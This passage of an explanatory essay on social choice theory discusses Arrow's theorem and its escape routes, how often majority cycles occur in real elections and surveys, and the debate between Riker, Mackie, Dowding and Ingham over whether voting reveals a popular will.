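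Livson and Prokopenko also proved the stronger result that there is always a profile that produces a cycle through every alternative on the list. A cycle among only three alternatives might be harmless if a fourth beat them all, because the group could choose the fourth. When the cycle includes every alternative, each one loses to another, so none is a clear winner. For pairwise majority with four alternatives, three voters who rank A, B, C, D; B, C, D, A; and C, D, A, B are enough to produce such a cycle. A beats B, B beats C and D beats A by 2 to 1, while C beats D unanimously. The result does not show how common such profiles are.

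### Giving up transitivity

A group could accept less than a full transitive ranking. In 1969 the economist Amartya Sen showed that the other four conditions are compatible if the group's strict preferences must be transitive but its ties need not be. One simple rule ranks one option above another only if everyone prefers it, and otherwise treats the two as tied. If one voter ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, A, B, then A is above B, but C is tied with both.

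This rule gives every person a veto. In a country of three million, a single dissenter turns an otherwise unanimous preference into a tie. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that all the rules that become available in this way have a similar defect. Each has a group of oligarchs, and the collective ranking puts A above B if all of them prefer A, but never if even one of them strictly prefers B. Gibbard called this a liberum veto oligarchy, after the old Polish parliament in which one member could block a decision. If the oligarchy includes everyone, its members are equal but can rarely decide anything. A smaller oligarchy can decide more, but when its members agree, other people's preferences have no effect.

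A still weaker requirement forbids only cycles of strict preference, so that at least one alternative is always unbeaten. Mackie notes that suitable supermajority rules can meet this requirement. Suppose the group prefers A to B only if more than two thirds of its members do, and otherwise treats them as tied. A cycle among three alternatives would need more than two thirds of the members to support each of its three preferences. But a member with a transitive ranking can share at most two of the three, so their average support is at most two thirds and the cycle cannot occur.

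The required majority grows with the number of alternatives. With k alternatives in a cycle, each person can agree with at most k − 1 of the k links, so avoiding every cycle requires majorities larger than (k − 1)/k. A hundred people choosing among ten options need at least 91 votes to put one option above another, and any ten of them can block it. With a hundred options, they need unanimity, and every person has a veto again. Some default must apply when the rule produces a tie. If the default is the status quo, a rule designed to avoid contradiction also gives a large advantage to whatever the government is already doing.

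### Giving up independence

Borda's rule always returns a transitive ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator, but its ranking of two alternatives can depend on which other alternatives are on the list. If only A and B stand in the first five-voter profile, A wins by 3 to 2. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, makes B the winner by 7 to 6. Adding D, a near copy of C that everyone ranks just below C, widens B's lead over A to 12 to 9.

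The popular science site Mapping Ignorance's *Voting theory* (2021) defends independence by arguing that, without it, whoever sets the agenda could decide between A and B by adding or removing an option such as C. This is a serious worry about real elections, where parties can put up extra candidates. But it is not strictly what Arrow's condition addresses, since the condition compares two profiles over the same list of alternatives, while the agenda-setter changes the list and leaves everyone's preferences alone.

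A voting method can violate Arrow's condition even if withdrawing one option never changes the order of the others. For example, a society could use the Borda count once to rank every option it might ever face, and then always choose the highest one available. Withdrawing C would never change the order of A and B, but a change in voters' opinions of C could. Arrow's own illustration mixes these two kinds of change. He imagined a candidate who dies after the poll, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. But the death changes only who is available, since voters' preferences stay the same. The philosopher Bengt Hansson concluded in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with a different one, though later writers have disputed this.

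A second defence of independence, made by the political scientist Iain McLean, is that without it voters could grossly manipulate elections. In the five-voter example, if the two voters' honest ranking is B, A, C, honest ballots elect A by 8 to 7. But if the two pretend to rank A last, behind C, their favourite B wins by 7 to 6. This is a good reason to distrust the Borda count when voters are determined to win, but a weaker reason to insist on independence, because a rule that keeps independence must violate another of Arrow's conditions, which might do more damage.

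Arrow also argued that people can observe preferences only among available options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the 2000 American presidential election to explain why Mackie was not convinced. If we want to know whether the public preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, preferences about Abraham Lincoln are irrelevant because he wasn't running. But Ralph Nader was on the ballot, and voters' opinions of him were as observable as their opinions of Gore and Bush. Arrow's condition excludes preferences about both Lincoln and Nader. Mackie objects that its name conflates two meanings of "irrelevant": unavailable, and not one of the two alternatives being compared.

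The economist Ian Little had raised a more general doubt in 1952. Independence compares the group's ranking with the ranking it would have if people's tastes were different. Little saw no reason why the two should be similar, since when tastes change we have "a new world and a new order". His objection has force if the ranking is a judgment about which state of society is best, given what people want now, but it has less force against a voting rule, which people must choose before an election and use again after their tastes have changed.

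Sometimes the excluded information bears directly on fairness. The economist Mark Fleurbaey gives the example of Ann, who has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob, who has three apples and eleven oranges. Someone proposes giving Ann one of Bob's apples and one of his oranges. Since each wants more fruit, Ann is in favour and Bob is against, whatever their tastes. Many people would also want to know whether either of them envies the other, which depends on whether Ann would prefer Bob's basket to her own and whether Bob would prefer hers. But swapping baskets is a different alternative from the two being compared, so a rule that meets Arrow's condition can't take their views of it into account.

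Mackie also argues that independence wastes information about majorities. In his example, one voter ranks the options X, Y, Z; 49 rank them Z, X, Y; and 49 rank them Y, Z, X. X beats Y by 50 to 49 and Y beats Z by 50 to 49, but Z beats X by 98 to 1. Pairwise majority voting produces a cycle in which the 98-to-1 result counts for no more than the two 50-to-49 results. The Borda count gives Z 147 points, Y 99 and X 51. Treating the cycle as a three-way tie would ignore that X is a bad choice for almost everyone.

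Todd Davies and colleagues (2006) tested whether ordinary people accept independence by showing them a series of profiles and asking which alternative the group should choose, without mentioning any voting rule. Mackie reports that almost all of them violated independence. This counts against defending the condition as common sense, but it doesn't show that the condition is mistaken. As Mackie concedes, people in such experiments may not have thought through the implications of their answers. They may not have considered, for instance, who would gain from adding options to the list.

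The strength of these arguments depends on what the collective ranking is for. Someone designing an election has to worry about rigged lists and false ballots, so they have good reason to want independence or something close to it. Someone who already has everyone's honest rankings and wants to know what would suit the group has much less reason to discard part of them. Even then, the discarded part is hard to interpret. The two voters who put C between B and A may strongly prefer B to A, or C may just resemble B, and the rankings alone aren't enough to tell which.

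### Restricting the profiles

The remaining option is to drop the requirement that the rule work for every possible set of individual rankings. Arrow accepted that a rule need not handle preferences that will never occur. For example, if people are dividing a pie and each cares only about their own slice, the rule needn't allow for someone who wants a smaller one.

Knowing that much about people does not always help. Suppose three selfish people are choosing among three ways to divide a pie cut into six pieces.

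| Division | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Y | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer Y to X, persons 2 and 3 prefer Z to Y, and persons 1 and 2 prefer X to Z, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Assuming that people are selfish excludes many profiles but not this one. A useful restriction has to exclude the cyclic combinations. The simplest requires that more than half the voters always share one ranking, which pairwise majority then returns. The best-known restriction that works is to single-peaked preferences, where the alternatives lie on one line, such as left to right, and each person likes options less the further they lie to either side of that person's favourite.

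This guarantee lasts only as long as people's preferences stay within the permitted set, and an election office can't reject ballots on the grounds that together they form a cycle. The restriction also has to hold quite widely, because Arrow's theorem can be proved even if opinion varies fully over just three alternatives. People who agree on how to rank a thousand policies can still produce a cycle among three others on which they disagree.

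The legal scholar Richard Pildes and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson criticised this solution in 1990 because it relies on the preferences people happen to have. Mackie replied that people need a voting rule for the societies they are likely to live in, not for every possible world. If real electorates almost never produce cycles, pairwise majority voting will give a transitive ranking nearly every time, although no theorem guarantees it.

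## How often do real majorities contradict themselves?

Estimates of how often majority cycles occur depend heavily on what theorists assume about voters' preferences. Many start by assuming that each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, whatever the others think. With three voters and three alternatives, a cycle occurs only if the voters hold ABC, BCA and CAB, one each, or the reverse rankings CBA, ACB and BAC. The voters can divide up each set in six ways, so 12 of the 216 equally likely combinations of rankings, or 5.6 percent, produce a cycle.

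In this model, cycles become somewhat more common with more voters, and much more common with more alternatives. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, review the exact results for very large electorates. With three alternatives, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists is 3/4 + (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3), or about 91.2 percent. Their formulas give these chances that there is none:

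| Alternatives | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no Condorcet winner | 8.8% | 17.5% | 25.1% | 31.5% | 36.9% | 48.9% |

A Condorcet winner has to beat every other alternative head-to-head, and each new alternative might beat the current winner. As the number of alternatives grows without limit, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists approaches zero.

*On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives* (Sauermann, 2022) shows that some assumptions make cycles even more likely. If each voter is equally likely to hold ABC, BCA or CAB and never holds the other three rankings, a large electorate will divide into roughly equal thirds, as in the three-voter cycle, so a cycle is almost certain.

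But when all rankings are equally likely, every pairwise contest is nearly a tie, because the voters have no shared leanings. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, discuss a model in which voters' rankings scatter around a common one. As the electorate grows, the common ranking's top alternative becomes almost certain to be the Condorcet winner.

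### Options on a line

The Scottish economist Duncan Black published a proof in 1948 that majority preferences don't cycle if voters' preferences are single-peaked. Suppose five residents are choosing a library's annual budget. Their favourite amounts are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9 million, and each of them likes a budget less the further it lies above or below their favourite. The median favourite, 4 million, beats every other amount. The residents who want 1, 2 and 4 million prefer it to anything higher, and those who want 4, 7 and 9 million prefer it to anything lower. It would still win if the last resident wanted 90 million.

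The majority ranking of the other budgets is transitive too. When preferences are single-peaked, nobody comparing a low, a middle and a high budget ranks the middle one last. So if a majority prefers low to middle, everyone in that majority ranks high last and therefore prefers low to high. This rules out a cycle in which low beats middle, middle beats high and high beats low. The same argument with low and high swapped rules out the reverse cycle. In Condorcet's three-voter example, each alternative is some voter's last choice, so no arrangement of the three on a line makes everyone's preferences single-peaked.

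### Two issues at once

The guarantee no longer holds when a group decides two things together. Suppose three councillors are setting a town's spending on schools and roads. Ana wants to spend 20 million on schools and 20 million on roads, Ben wants 28 and 20, and Carla wants 20 and 28. On a graph with schools on one axis and roads on the other, each councillor prefers whichever plan is closer to their ideal point. The council starts with a plan to spend 22 million on each, and the chair proposes four changes in turn. The table gives each plan's distance from each councillor's ideal point.

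| Plan (schools, roads) | Ana | Ben | Carla | Who prefers it to the plan before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, 22 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 | |
| 25, 25 | 7.1 | 5.8 | 5.8 | Ben and Carla |
| 25, 16 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 13.0 | Ana and Ben |
| 16, 16 | 5.7 | 12.6 | 12.6 | Ana and Carla |
| 31, 31 | 15.6 | 11.4 | 11.4 | Ben and Carla |

Every change wins by two votes to one, yet all three councillors prefer the first plan to the last. Each time, the chair finds a plan that suits two councillors slightly better, regardless of its effect on the third.

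The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in the 1970s that majorities normally contradict themselves when policy has two or more dimensions. Whoever controls the agenda can nearly always find a series of majority votes that leads from any policy to any other. The exception, which Charles Plott identified in 1967, is when voters' favorite policies balance around a central one, so that each voter on one side has a counterpart in exactly the opposite direction. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, consider such balance highly unlikely in a large national election.

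This works only if the chair knows what everyone wants, can propose anything, and can stop the voting at the right moment. If Ana could propose the original plan again at the end, it would win unanimously. The councillors must also vote each time for whichever of the two plans they prefer, without thinking about what the chair will propose next.

Approximate balance may be enough to prevent cycles among a few candidates. *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (Song, 2021) describes a model in which voters' ideal points follow a bell curve around a centre. In a large electorate, the candidate closer to the centre wins every pairwise contest, so the chance of a cycle approaches zero, even with several dimensions. Theory can therefore predict almost any frequency of cycles, from none to nearly 100 percent.

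### What elections and polls show

Most election results don't show how often majorities contradict themselves, because an ordinary ballot records only a first choice. In 2014, Adrian Van Deemen reviewed the studies that had reconstructed fuller rankings. They covered 265 elections, large and small, and 25 of these had a cycle, a rate of 9.4 percent. This is close to the prediction for three random alternatives, but the sample was far from random. Most of the studies looked at only a few elections, as Song points out, and a researcher who finds a cycle has more reason to publish than one who doesn't. Van Deemen thought the question was still unsettled.

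Barbaro and Kurella avoided that problem by analysing a whole collection of surveys, taken after 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the average survey had about 1,730 usable respondents. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, counted equal ratings as indifference, and compared every pair of parties or candidates.

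They found one election without a Condorcet winner, the Peruvian presidential election of 2011. Even that cycle disappeared when they weighted the answers to correct for groups of voters that the survey had under-represented. To check whether sampling error had hidden other cycles, they drew 10,000 new samples from each survey's respondents. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of these samples had a cycle.

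The surveys have gaps. Earlier researchers identified two likely cycles in national elections, in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016. The Danish election predates the surveys, and Barbaro and Kurella had to leave out most American presidential elections because the surveys covered only two candidates.

Ranked ballots are better evidence because they come from people who were actually voting. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) examined several large collections of these ballots, along with polls from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website.

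| Collection | Elections or polls | Average options | Average voters | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australia, 2015–2023 | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 9* | 33* | 5,884 (26.4%) |

*Averages for the polls that had a Condorcet winner.*

The American collection covers elections for public office and 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association. Both cycles in the collection were close. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race with about 10,000 voters, Cam Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. Voters could rank only three of the five candidates, so the ballots may have left out enough preferences to create or hide a 15-vote majority. The second cycle was in a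 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, with margins of 46, 299 and 557 votes.

These rates may be misleadingly low because they include elections in which more than half the voters rank the same candidate first, which automatically makes that candidate the Condorcet winner. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) therefore covers only elections in which no candidate had a majority of first choices. Earlier researchers had checked 147 of these elections and found only one without a Condorcet winner, so cycles are rare even when no candidate has a first-choice majority.

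### Why the online polls are different

Some of the online polls without a Condorcet winner have ties instead of cycles. Todd and Volić count a tied pair as a win for neither side, so if two friends disagree about which of two films to see, their poll has no Condorcet winner, even though their preferences form no cycle. Ties are common in small groups. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari derive a formula for the chance of a tie between two options, which is about √(2/(πn)) when opinion is evenly divided and the number of voters, n, is even. That is about 25 percent with 10 voters, 8 percent with 100 and less than 1 percent with 10,000.

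Small groups also produce more accidental majorities. If 55 percent of a large population prefers A to B, most people in a sample of nine will often prefer B, and two or three such accidents can produce a cycle. In an earlier set of about 10,000 polls, Andrew Myers, who runs the polling website, found cycles in 17 percent of those with at least 10 votes. The figure was 2.1 percent for polls with at least 100 votes and 1.2 percent for those with at least 300, about the same as in Scottish council elections. The number of voters therefore seems to explain most of the difference between the polls and the elections. The polls also had more options, which in theory should make cycles more common.

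Elections also have the advantage that voters share a rough idea of left and right. Their preferences are rarely single-peaked in the strict sense. Barbaro and Kurella note that almost every possible ranking turns up in a large survey. But people usually rate a party lower the further it is from their own position, and few rank a centrist party last.

The Dutch election of 2017 shows why that is usually enough. Among 938 survey respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Despite these narrow margins, a handful of different answers would have been unlikely to produce a cycle. One way to get a cycle would be for both results to reverse while D66 still beat GroenLinks. The only people who help to reverse both are those who rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last. This is an odd ranking for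 someone who thinks in terms of left and right, and only 50 respondents held it. The other way would be for GroenLinks to overtake D66, which also led it only narrowly, while the other two results stood. But anyone who ranks GroenLinks above D66 must also rank either the VVD above D66 or GroenLinks above the VVD, which works against at least one of the other results this cycle needs. Barbaro and Kurella found that the existence of a Condorcet winner held up when they drew new samples.

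Majority preferences can form a cycle even when almost all voters share a left-right scale. In Mackie's example of 99 voters, only one ranks Z last, so with Z in the middle of the scale, everyone else's preferences are single-peaked. That one voter creates a cycle, but only because the other 98 are split exactly in half between two rankings.

Politics often has more than one dimension. Barbaro and Kurella found that the best explanation of people's ratings required three underlying factors in 49 percent of elections and two in another 34 percent. McKelvey's theorem could therefore apply to many of these electorates. But the theorem concerns a chair who can propose any point in the space, while these voters were choosing among nine parties at most.

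The measured rate also depends on how researchers count cycles. Song used German surveys from 1977 to 2019 in which people rated politicians, and checked every possible set of three politicians for cycles. He found 206 cycles in 181,579 sets, or about 0.11 percent, far below the 8.8 percent that random rankings would produce. But the average survey asked about more than ten politicians, which makes over a hundred sets of three. With 206 cycles across 1,022 surveys, as many as one survey in five may have contained a cycle. Many of these cycles may have been among unpopular politicians, where they don't affect who comes first. Such cycles matter more to someone who wants a complete collective ranking, which is what Arrow asked for, than to someone who only needs a winner.

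### Options that nobody votes on

All these data describe choices among options that someone had already selected. Ten yes-or-no issues can be combined into 1,024 programmes, but an election with five parties offers only five. Party nominations remove more candidates before the public votes. In a legislature, committees and party leaders decide which amendments come to a vote, and members then vote on a few pairs without recording how they rank everything else. This is one reason scholars still dispute the cycles that Riker reconstructed from American history.

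The missing options could make a large difference. Suppose a government has a fixed sum to divide among three groups of equal size, and everyone wants as much as possible for their own group. In any division, at least one group gets something, and the other two would prefer to split that group's share between themselves. Every division therefore loses to another by two to one. But if an election offers only an equal split and two schemes that each give everything to one group, the equal split beats both schemes by two to one, and a researcher would correctly record it as a Condorcet winner.

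Real people aren't that selfish, and many would refuse to take everything from a third of the population, so the example doesn't prove that cycles are everywhere among options that never reach a ballot. The election data can't show that they are absent either. Researchers could learn more by asking people to rank many policies that no party has proposed, though respondents may not have settled views about policies they have never heard of.

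Hidalgo's software agents would make this gap more important, because they could presumably vote on many versions of each bill without parties first narrowing the choice. Their users' preferences might be as orderly as those of the voters in these studies, but the agents would compare a much larger and more varied set of options than any electorate has faced. If someone kept the number of options manageable by choosing which versions the agents compare, that person would have some of the power of McKelvey's chair.

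## Does social choice theory show that there is no will of the people?

William Riker, an American political scientist at the University of Rochester, gave the best-known argument that social choice theory shows there is no will of the people. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he used the results of Arrow, McKelvey and others to argue that no one can learn from an election what the people want. Riker used "populism" to mean two claims, not the politics of populist parties. *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham 2013) quotes both: that policy ought to be what the people as a body want, and that people are free when their wishes are law. Riker thought that populism failed "merely because it is empty", not because it was immoral.

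### Riker's argument

Riker's case runs roughly as follows:

- Different voting rules, all of them fair by ordinary standards, can pick different winners from the same ballots.
- Nobody can measure the popular will except by using some such rule, so nobody can show that one of these winners is the right one.
- Majority preferences can form a cycle, and then the result may depend on who sets the agenda.
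- Voters can misreport their preferences and leaders can manipulate the agenda, and an outsider who sees only the votes can't tell whether they did.
- An election result therefore has no meaning as an expression of the popular will. Voters can still remove officials, and democracy requires nothing more.

In *Can Populism Be Defended?*, Dowding (2006) distinguishes two kinds of populist that Riker argued against. One believes that there is a single correct way to add up people's preferences, and Riker answered with Arrow's theorem. The other admits that several rules are reasonable, picks one, and calls its winner the popular will. Riker replied that voters may cast insincere ballots, so even an agreed rule might not produce the result people really want.

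Arrow's theorem alone can't refute the first opponent, since someone who thinks it is a mistake to require independence of irrelevant alternatives can accept the theorem and still believe that the Borda count is the correct rule. Riker therefore also needed to show that nobody has a good enough argument for any particular rule.

Dowding also points out that Riker began by defining the general will as the objectively correct common interest, as Rousseau did, but then argued only about preferences. In 1986, Jules Coleman, John Ferejohn and Joshua Cohen used this gap to argue against Riker that a populist can, like Condorcet, treat votes as imperfect evidence of a common good, so conflicting results don't prove that there is no common good. Mackie accepts this reply but doesn't think it is enough, since Riker could grant that there is a common good and still say that manipulation and the choice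 of rule make votes useless as evidence of it. The dispute then depends on how arbitrary election results are.

### Five rules and five winners

In *Who Should Win This Election*, Malkevitch (1999) gave students 55 ballots that ranked five choices and asked them who should win, and what democracies should learn if reasonable methods disagree. The best-known set of ballots of this size follows.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
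|---|---|
| 18 | A, D, E, C, B |
| 12 | B, E, D, C, A |
| 10 | C, B, E, D, A |
| 9 | D, C, E, B, A |
| 4 | E, B, D, C, A |
| 2 | E, C, D, B, A |

The American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections* shows that five common voting methods can elect five different candidates from the same 55 ballots.

| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first places) | A 18, B 12, C 10, D 9, E 6 | A |
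| Two-round runoff | The top two, A and B, advance, and B wins 37–18 | B |
| Instant runoff | E, D and B drop out in turn, and C beats A 37–18 | C |
| Borda count | D 136, E 134, C 107, B 101, A 72 | D |
| Pairwise majority | E beats A 37–18, B 33–22, C 36–19 and D 28–27 | E |

Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers each of that candidate's ballots to the next remaining choice. E is eliminated first, and four of its ballots go to B and two to C, so A has 18, B has 16, C has 12 and D has 9. D is eliminated next, and its nine ballots go to C, which leaves B last with 16. B's ballots then all go to C, which beats A by 37 to 18.

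The pairwise contests give the complete and transitive ranking E, D, C, B, A, so there is no majority cycle. Counting first-place votes gives the exact reverse order. Riker was therefore right that fair-looking rules can disagree, and they can do so even when majority preferences are consistent.

But the example doesn't show that all five winners have an equal claim. A wins under plurality even though 37 of the 55 voters rank A last. D and E take the top two places under both the Borda count and pairwise majority, which use each voter's full ranking. If one voter had moved D just above E, D would have won under both. One could reasonably say that these voters want D or E and that the ballots barely decide between them. This popular will is vaguer than populists hoped for, but it still excludes the other three candidates.

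### Mackie's reply

In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the most detailed reply to Riker, Gerry Mackie argued that voting rules give different results mainly in examples that theorists have invented for the purpose, and usually give the same result when applied to real voters' preferences. Levin and Nalebuff found some support for this when they compared the results of many rules on the ballots from 30 British union elections. Apart from plurality and the single transferable vote (called instant runoff when there is one winner), the rules all picked the same winner in each election.

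This helps someone choosing a new rule more than someone defending existing elections, since plurality is one of the exceptions and Britain, India and most of the United States use it. A trivial difference in the ballots can also make two rules disagree. In the 2022 Oakland school board race, which had one of the two cycles in the American data, Nick Resnick lost under instant runoff but would have won under plurality or a two-round runoff. According to *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023), the two kinds of runoff gave different results only because a handful of ballots for write-in candidates passed to their next choices and changed which candidates reached the final round. The article adds that the two methods rarely disagree in real elections.

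Riker also claimed to have found cycles in American history. The most famous was in the presidential election of 1860, which Abraham Lincoln won with about 40 percent of the vote against Stephen Douglas, John Breckinridge and John Bell. Riker argued that Lincoln's side won by making slavery the main issue, which split the Democratic majority, and that the electorate's preferences among the candidates formed a cycle. But each voter chose only one candidate, so Riker had to estimate their second and third choices. Mackie made different estimates, which he argued fitted the history better, and found no cycle.

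The votes can't show who was right. To know whether Douglas would have beaten Bell, for example, we would need to know how the supporters of Lincoln and Breckinridge, who cast about 58 percent of the votes, ranked Douglas and Bell. The election is therefore poor evidence for Riker's thesis, though it doesn't prove the opposite.

Votes in Congress are also hard to interpret because members can vote strategically. In 1956 the House of Representatives debated federal money for school buildings. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black congressman from New York, proposed denying the money to segregated schools. The House adopted his amendment and then rejected the amended bill. Riker inferred a cycle among the original bill, the amended bill and no bill. But members who opposed school aid had a good reason to vote for the amendment even if they disliked it, because southern members would then stop supporting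 the bill. Mackie found that members openly told their colleagues they were voting strategically, and he concluded that there was no cycle in their real preferences. He reached the same conclusion about the Wilmot Proviso, an 1840s proposal to ban slavery in territory taken from Mexico.

Dowding considers this historical work the finest part of Mackie's book. Riker and his followers had surveyed nearly three thousand years of politics and produced only a dozen or so cases of a leader controlling a result through the agenda. In each case, Mackie argued that the manipulation didn't happen or that the evidence for it was very weak. But Dowding objects to one omission. In 1978 Charles Plott and Michael Levine described how they had steered their flying club's choice of aircraft by designing the agenda. Mackie set the case aside as distasteful, but that doesn't show that the manipulation failed.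 Dowding suggests that it worked because the organisers knew much more than the other members, so the case is also an argument for sharing information.

Riker's claim that manipulation is undetectable has a logical weakness. He sometimes reasoned that because we can't be sure a given result is free of manipulation, we can never know what voters want. Dowding compares this to concluding, after mishearing one remark, that you can never know what anyone has said. If manipulation changed one election result in fifty and nobody could tell which one, an observer could still be 98 percent confident in any given result.

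Mackie also found Riker inconsistent, since a leader can't manipulate a vote without knowing roughly what the voters want. This objection is less convincing, because a party whip may learn members' preferences in private conversation while the public sees only the final vote.

Mackie still had to answer McKelvey's theorem that an agenda can lead a majority to almost any outcome when policy has two or more dimensions. He relies on work by William Bianco and colleagues on the "uncovered set". An option is in this set if no other option beats both it and everything it beats. Voters who think ahead should end up with such an option, and the set is usually a small region near the centre of opinion. Bianco and colleagues found that about 93 percent of the outcomes in earlier voting experiments fell within it. Mackie concludes that democratic voting has the virtues of equality, because it gives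 each person's view the same weight, and centrality, because it chooses something close to the middle of those views.

Ingham replies that this confuses two meanings of "cycle". In one sense, a group cycles if it keeps changing its decision from A to C to B and back to A. In the other, a group has a cycle if majorities of its members prefer C to A, B to C and A to B, even if it decides only once. The experimenters had given their subjects preferences without a Condorcet winner, so although the groups settled near the centre, some majority would still have preferred a different outcome. Mackie's evidence therefore counts against the fear that majority rule is chaotic, but it doesn't show that the central outcome was what the people wanted, unless being central is enough to make an outcome the people's will.

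### Dowding's doubts about the theory

Dowding thinks Mackie won the historical argument but lost the theoretical one. His main example adapts one that Mackie used to support the Borda count. A university is holding a reception for five people from the business school and four theologians, and the caterer will serve only one drink. The business school ranks the options beer, coffee, water, tea, milk, pop. The theologians don't drink alcohol, so they put beer last and keep the rest in the same order. Beer beats coffee by five votes to four, but the Borda count chooses coffee by 40 points to 25, which seems kinder.

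Then the caterer adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list. The business school ranks them just below beer, and the theologians rank them below everything else. The Borda count now chooses beer by 61 points to 56. The theologians want beer no more than before, but the extra drinks have widened the gap between beer and coffee on the business school's ballots. Dowding argues that the Borda count measures how many options voters rank between two others, not how strongly they prefer one to the other.

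Dowding adds that our sympathy for the theologians probably doesn't come from any idea of the general will. If the five from the business school were alcoholics with desperate cravings, most of us would still side with the people who can't drink what the majority chose. He would protect them with a special right instead of looking for a cleverer way to count votes. This seems correct, but it's an argument about what a group should do, so a populist could agree that the theologians deserve protection and still say that the group's will was for beer.

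Dowding also defends Riker's claim that voting can't reveal what people really want. If the popular will is a ranking of every possible state of society, no ballot comes close to recording it, because a ballot lists only the candidates who stood. Most voters would probably prefer someone who isn't on it. But this proves less than Riker needed, because a vote between two candidates may be good evidence about which of them more people prefer, even if it provides no evidence about the thousands who didn't run.

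Dowding notes that the same reasoning applies to markets. Someone who buys beer instead of champagne shows what they prefer at those prices and on that income, not what they would choose without those limits. So Riker's argument does not support replacing votes with markets on the grounds that markets reveal what the public wants.

### Why rare cycles might still matter

Mackie's defence depends on cycles being rare. Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, argues that their rarity doesn't matter, because the populist makes a claim about what legitimacy is. On this view, an election result is legitimate only if it expresses the will of the people, which Ingham takes to mean that the people consider it no worse than any other available result. A claim like this has to hold in possible cases as well as common ones. If someone says that killing is wrong only because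 it hurts, we can object that painless murder is also wrong, and the rarity of painless murders doesn't answer the objection.

Ingham imagines an election with three candidates in which everyone votes and is well informed, sincere and decent. The campaigns are honest, the discussion is good, and social inequality does not distort the result. Officials count the votes accurately by the Borda method, and B wins. But one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. If the people prefer whatever a majority prefers, they consider B worse than A, so the populist must call B's victory illegitimate. The same would be true if A or C had won, so the populist has to say that no legitimate result was possible, although nobody did anything wrong and no institution failed. Ingham finds this absurd and rejects the populist's principle.

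Populists could reply that the case is too strange for us to trust our intuitions about it. If A is on the left, B is a moderate and C is on the right, a third of the voters must rank the moderate last. Ingham points out that real surveys find people with such rankings, so we only have to imagine more of them. That is surely easier than imagining an electorate in which everyone behaves impeccably. Populists also can't easily restrict their principle to cases where preferences are orderly, since people need a principle of democratic legitimacy precisely because they disagree.

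The difficulty comes from combining rankings, whatever they are about, so it remains even if votes express judgments about the common good. Majorities can judge A better for the country than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

A more promising reply is that when majority preferences form a cycle, the people are collectively indifferent, so any of the three results is acceptable. But this changes what "the people prefer" means, because two thirds of them may prefer A to B. It is even harder to call the people indifferent in Mackie's example, where 98 of 99 voters prefer Z to X. Larger cycles can include a unanimous preference. In the earlier four-option cycle, from the rankings A, B, C, D; B, C, D, A; and C, D, A, B, every voter prefers C to D, yet a populist who calls every cycle a tie would have to say that the people are indifferent between them.

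Populists might instead say that in such cases the people have no will. Ingham answers that if there is no will, no result can express it, so every result is still illegitimate under the principle. This works against the principle as he states it, but a populist could adopt a weaker one, that a result is illegitimate if it defies a will the people do have. The weaker principle doesn't apply to elections with a cycle, so Ingham's example isn't a counterexample to it. It also keeps much of what people care about when they complain that a government has ignored an overwhelming majority. But the populist then needs something else to make a decision legitimate when there is no will. If they accept that fair procedures can do this in a cycle, they have to explain why fair procedures aren't enough everywhere else.

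They could also require more than a bare majority before saying that the people prefer something. Ingham shows that any requirement short of unanimity still allows a cycle once there are enough options. If the requirement is three quarters, four options are enough. Let a quarter of the voters hold each of the rankings A, B, C, D; B, C, D, A; C, D, A, B; and D, A, B, C. Then three quarters prefer A to B, three quarters B to C, three quarters C to D, and three quarters D to A. Whichever option wins, three quarters of the voters prefer the same alternative to it.

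The remaining reply is to define the popular will by a rule that never produces cycles, such as the Borda count. Ingham concedes that his example then fails, because some option always comes top. He objects that such a definition is no longer about what people prefer. In the 55-voter election, the Borda count puts D above E, although a majority prefers E to D. If A, B and C withdrew, it would put E above D by 28 to 27, even though nobody had changed their mind about either. Ingham thinks calling this a definition of the popular will would be "false advertising".

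This is the weakest part of Ingham's argument. He appeals to our ordinary idea of what a group wants, but nearly everyone Davies and colleagues tested violated independence when choosing for a group. Ingham also assumes that the popular will depends only on how people rank the options. As he acknowledges, anyone who thinks it also depends on how strongly people feel can reject the argument at the start.

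If Ingham's argument works, it shows that a decision can be legitimate without a single popular will behind it, but not that the people never have a will. When one option beats every other by a wide margin and most reasonable rules choose it, "the people want this" has a clear enough meaning. Riker needed the stronger conclusion that such statements are always meaningless, and neither Arrow's theorem nor the historical evidence supports it.

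### Deciding without a single will

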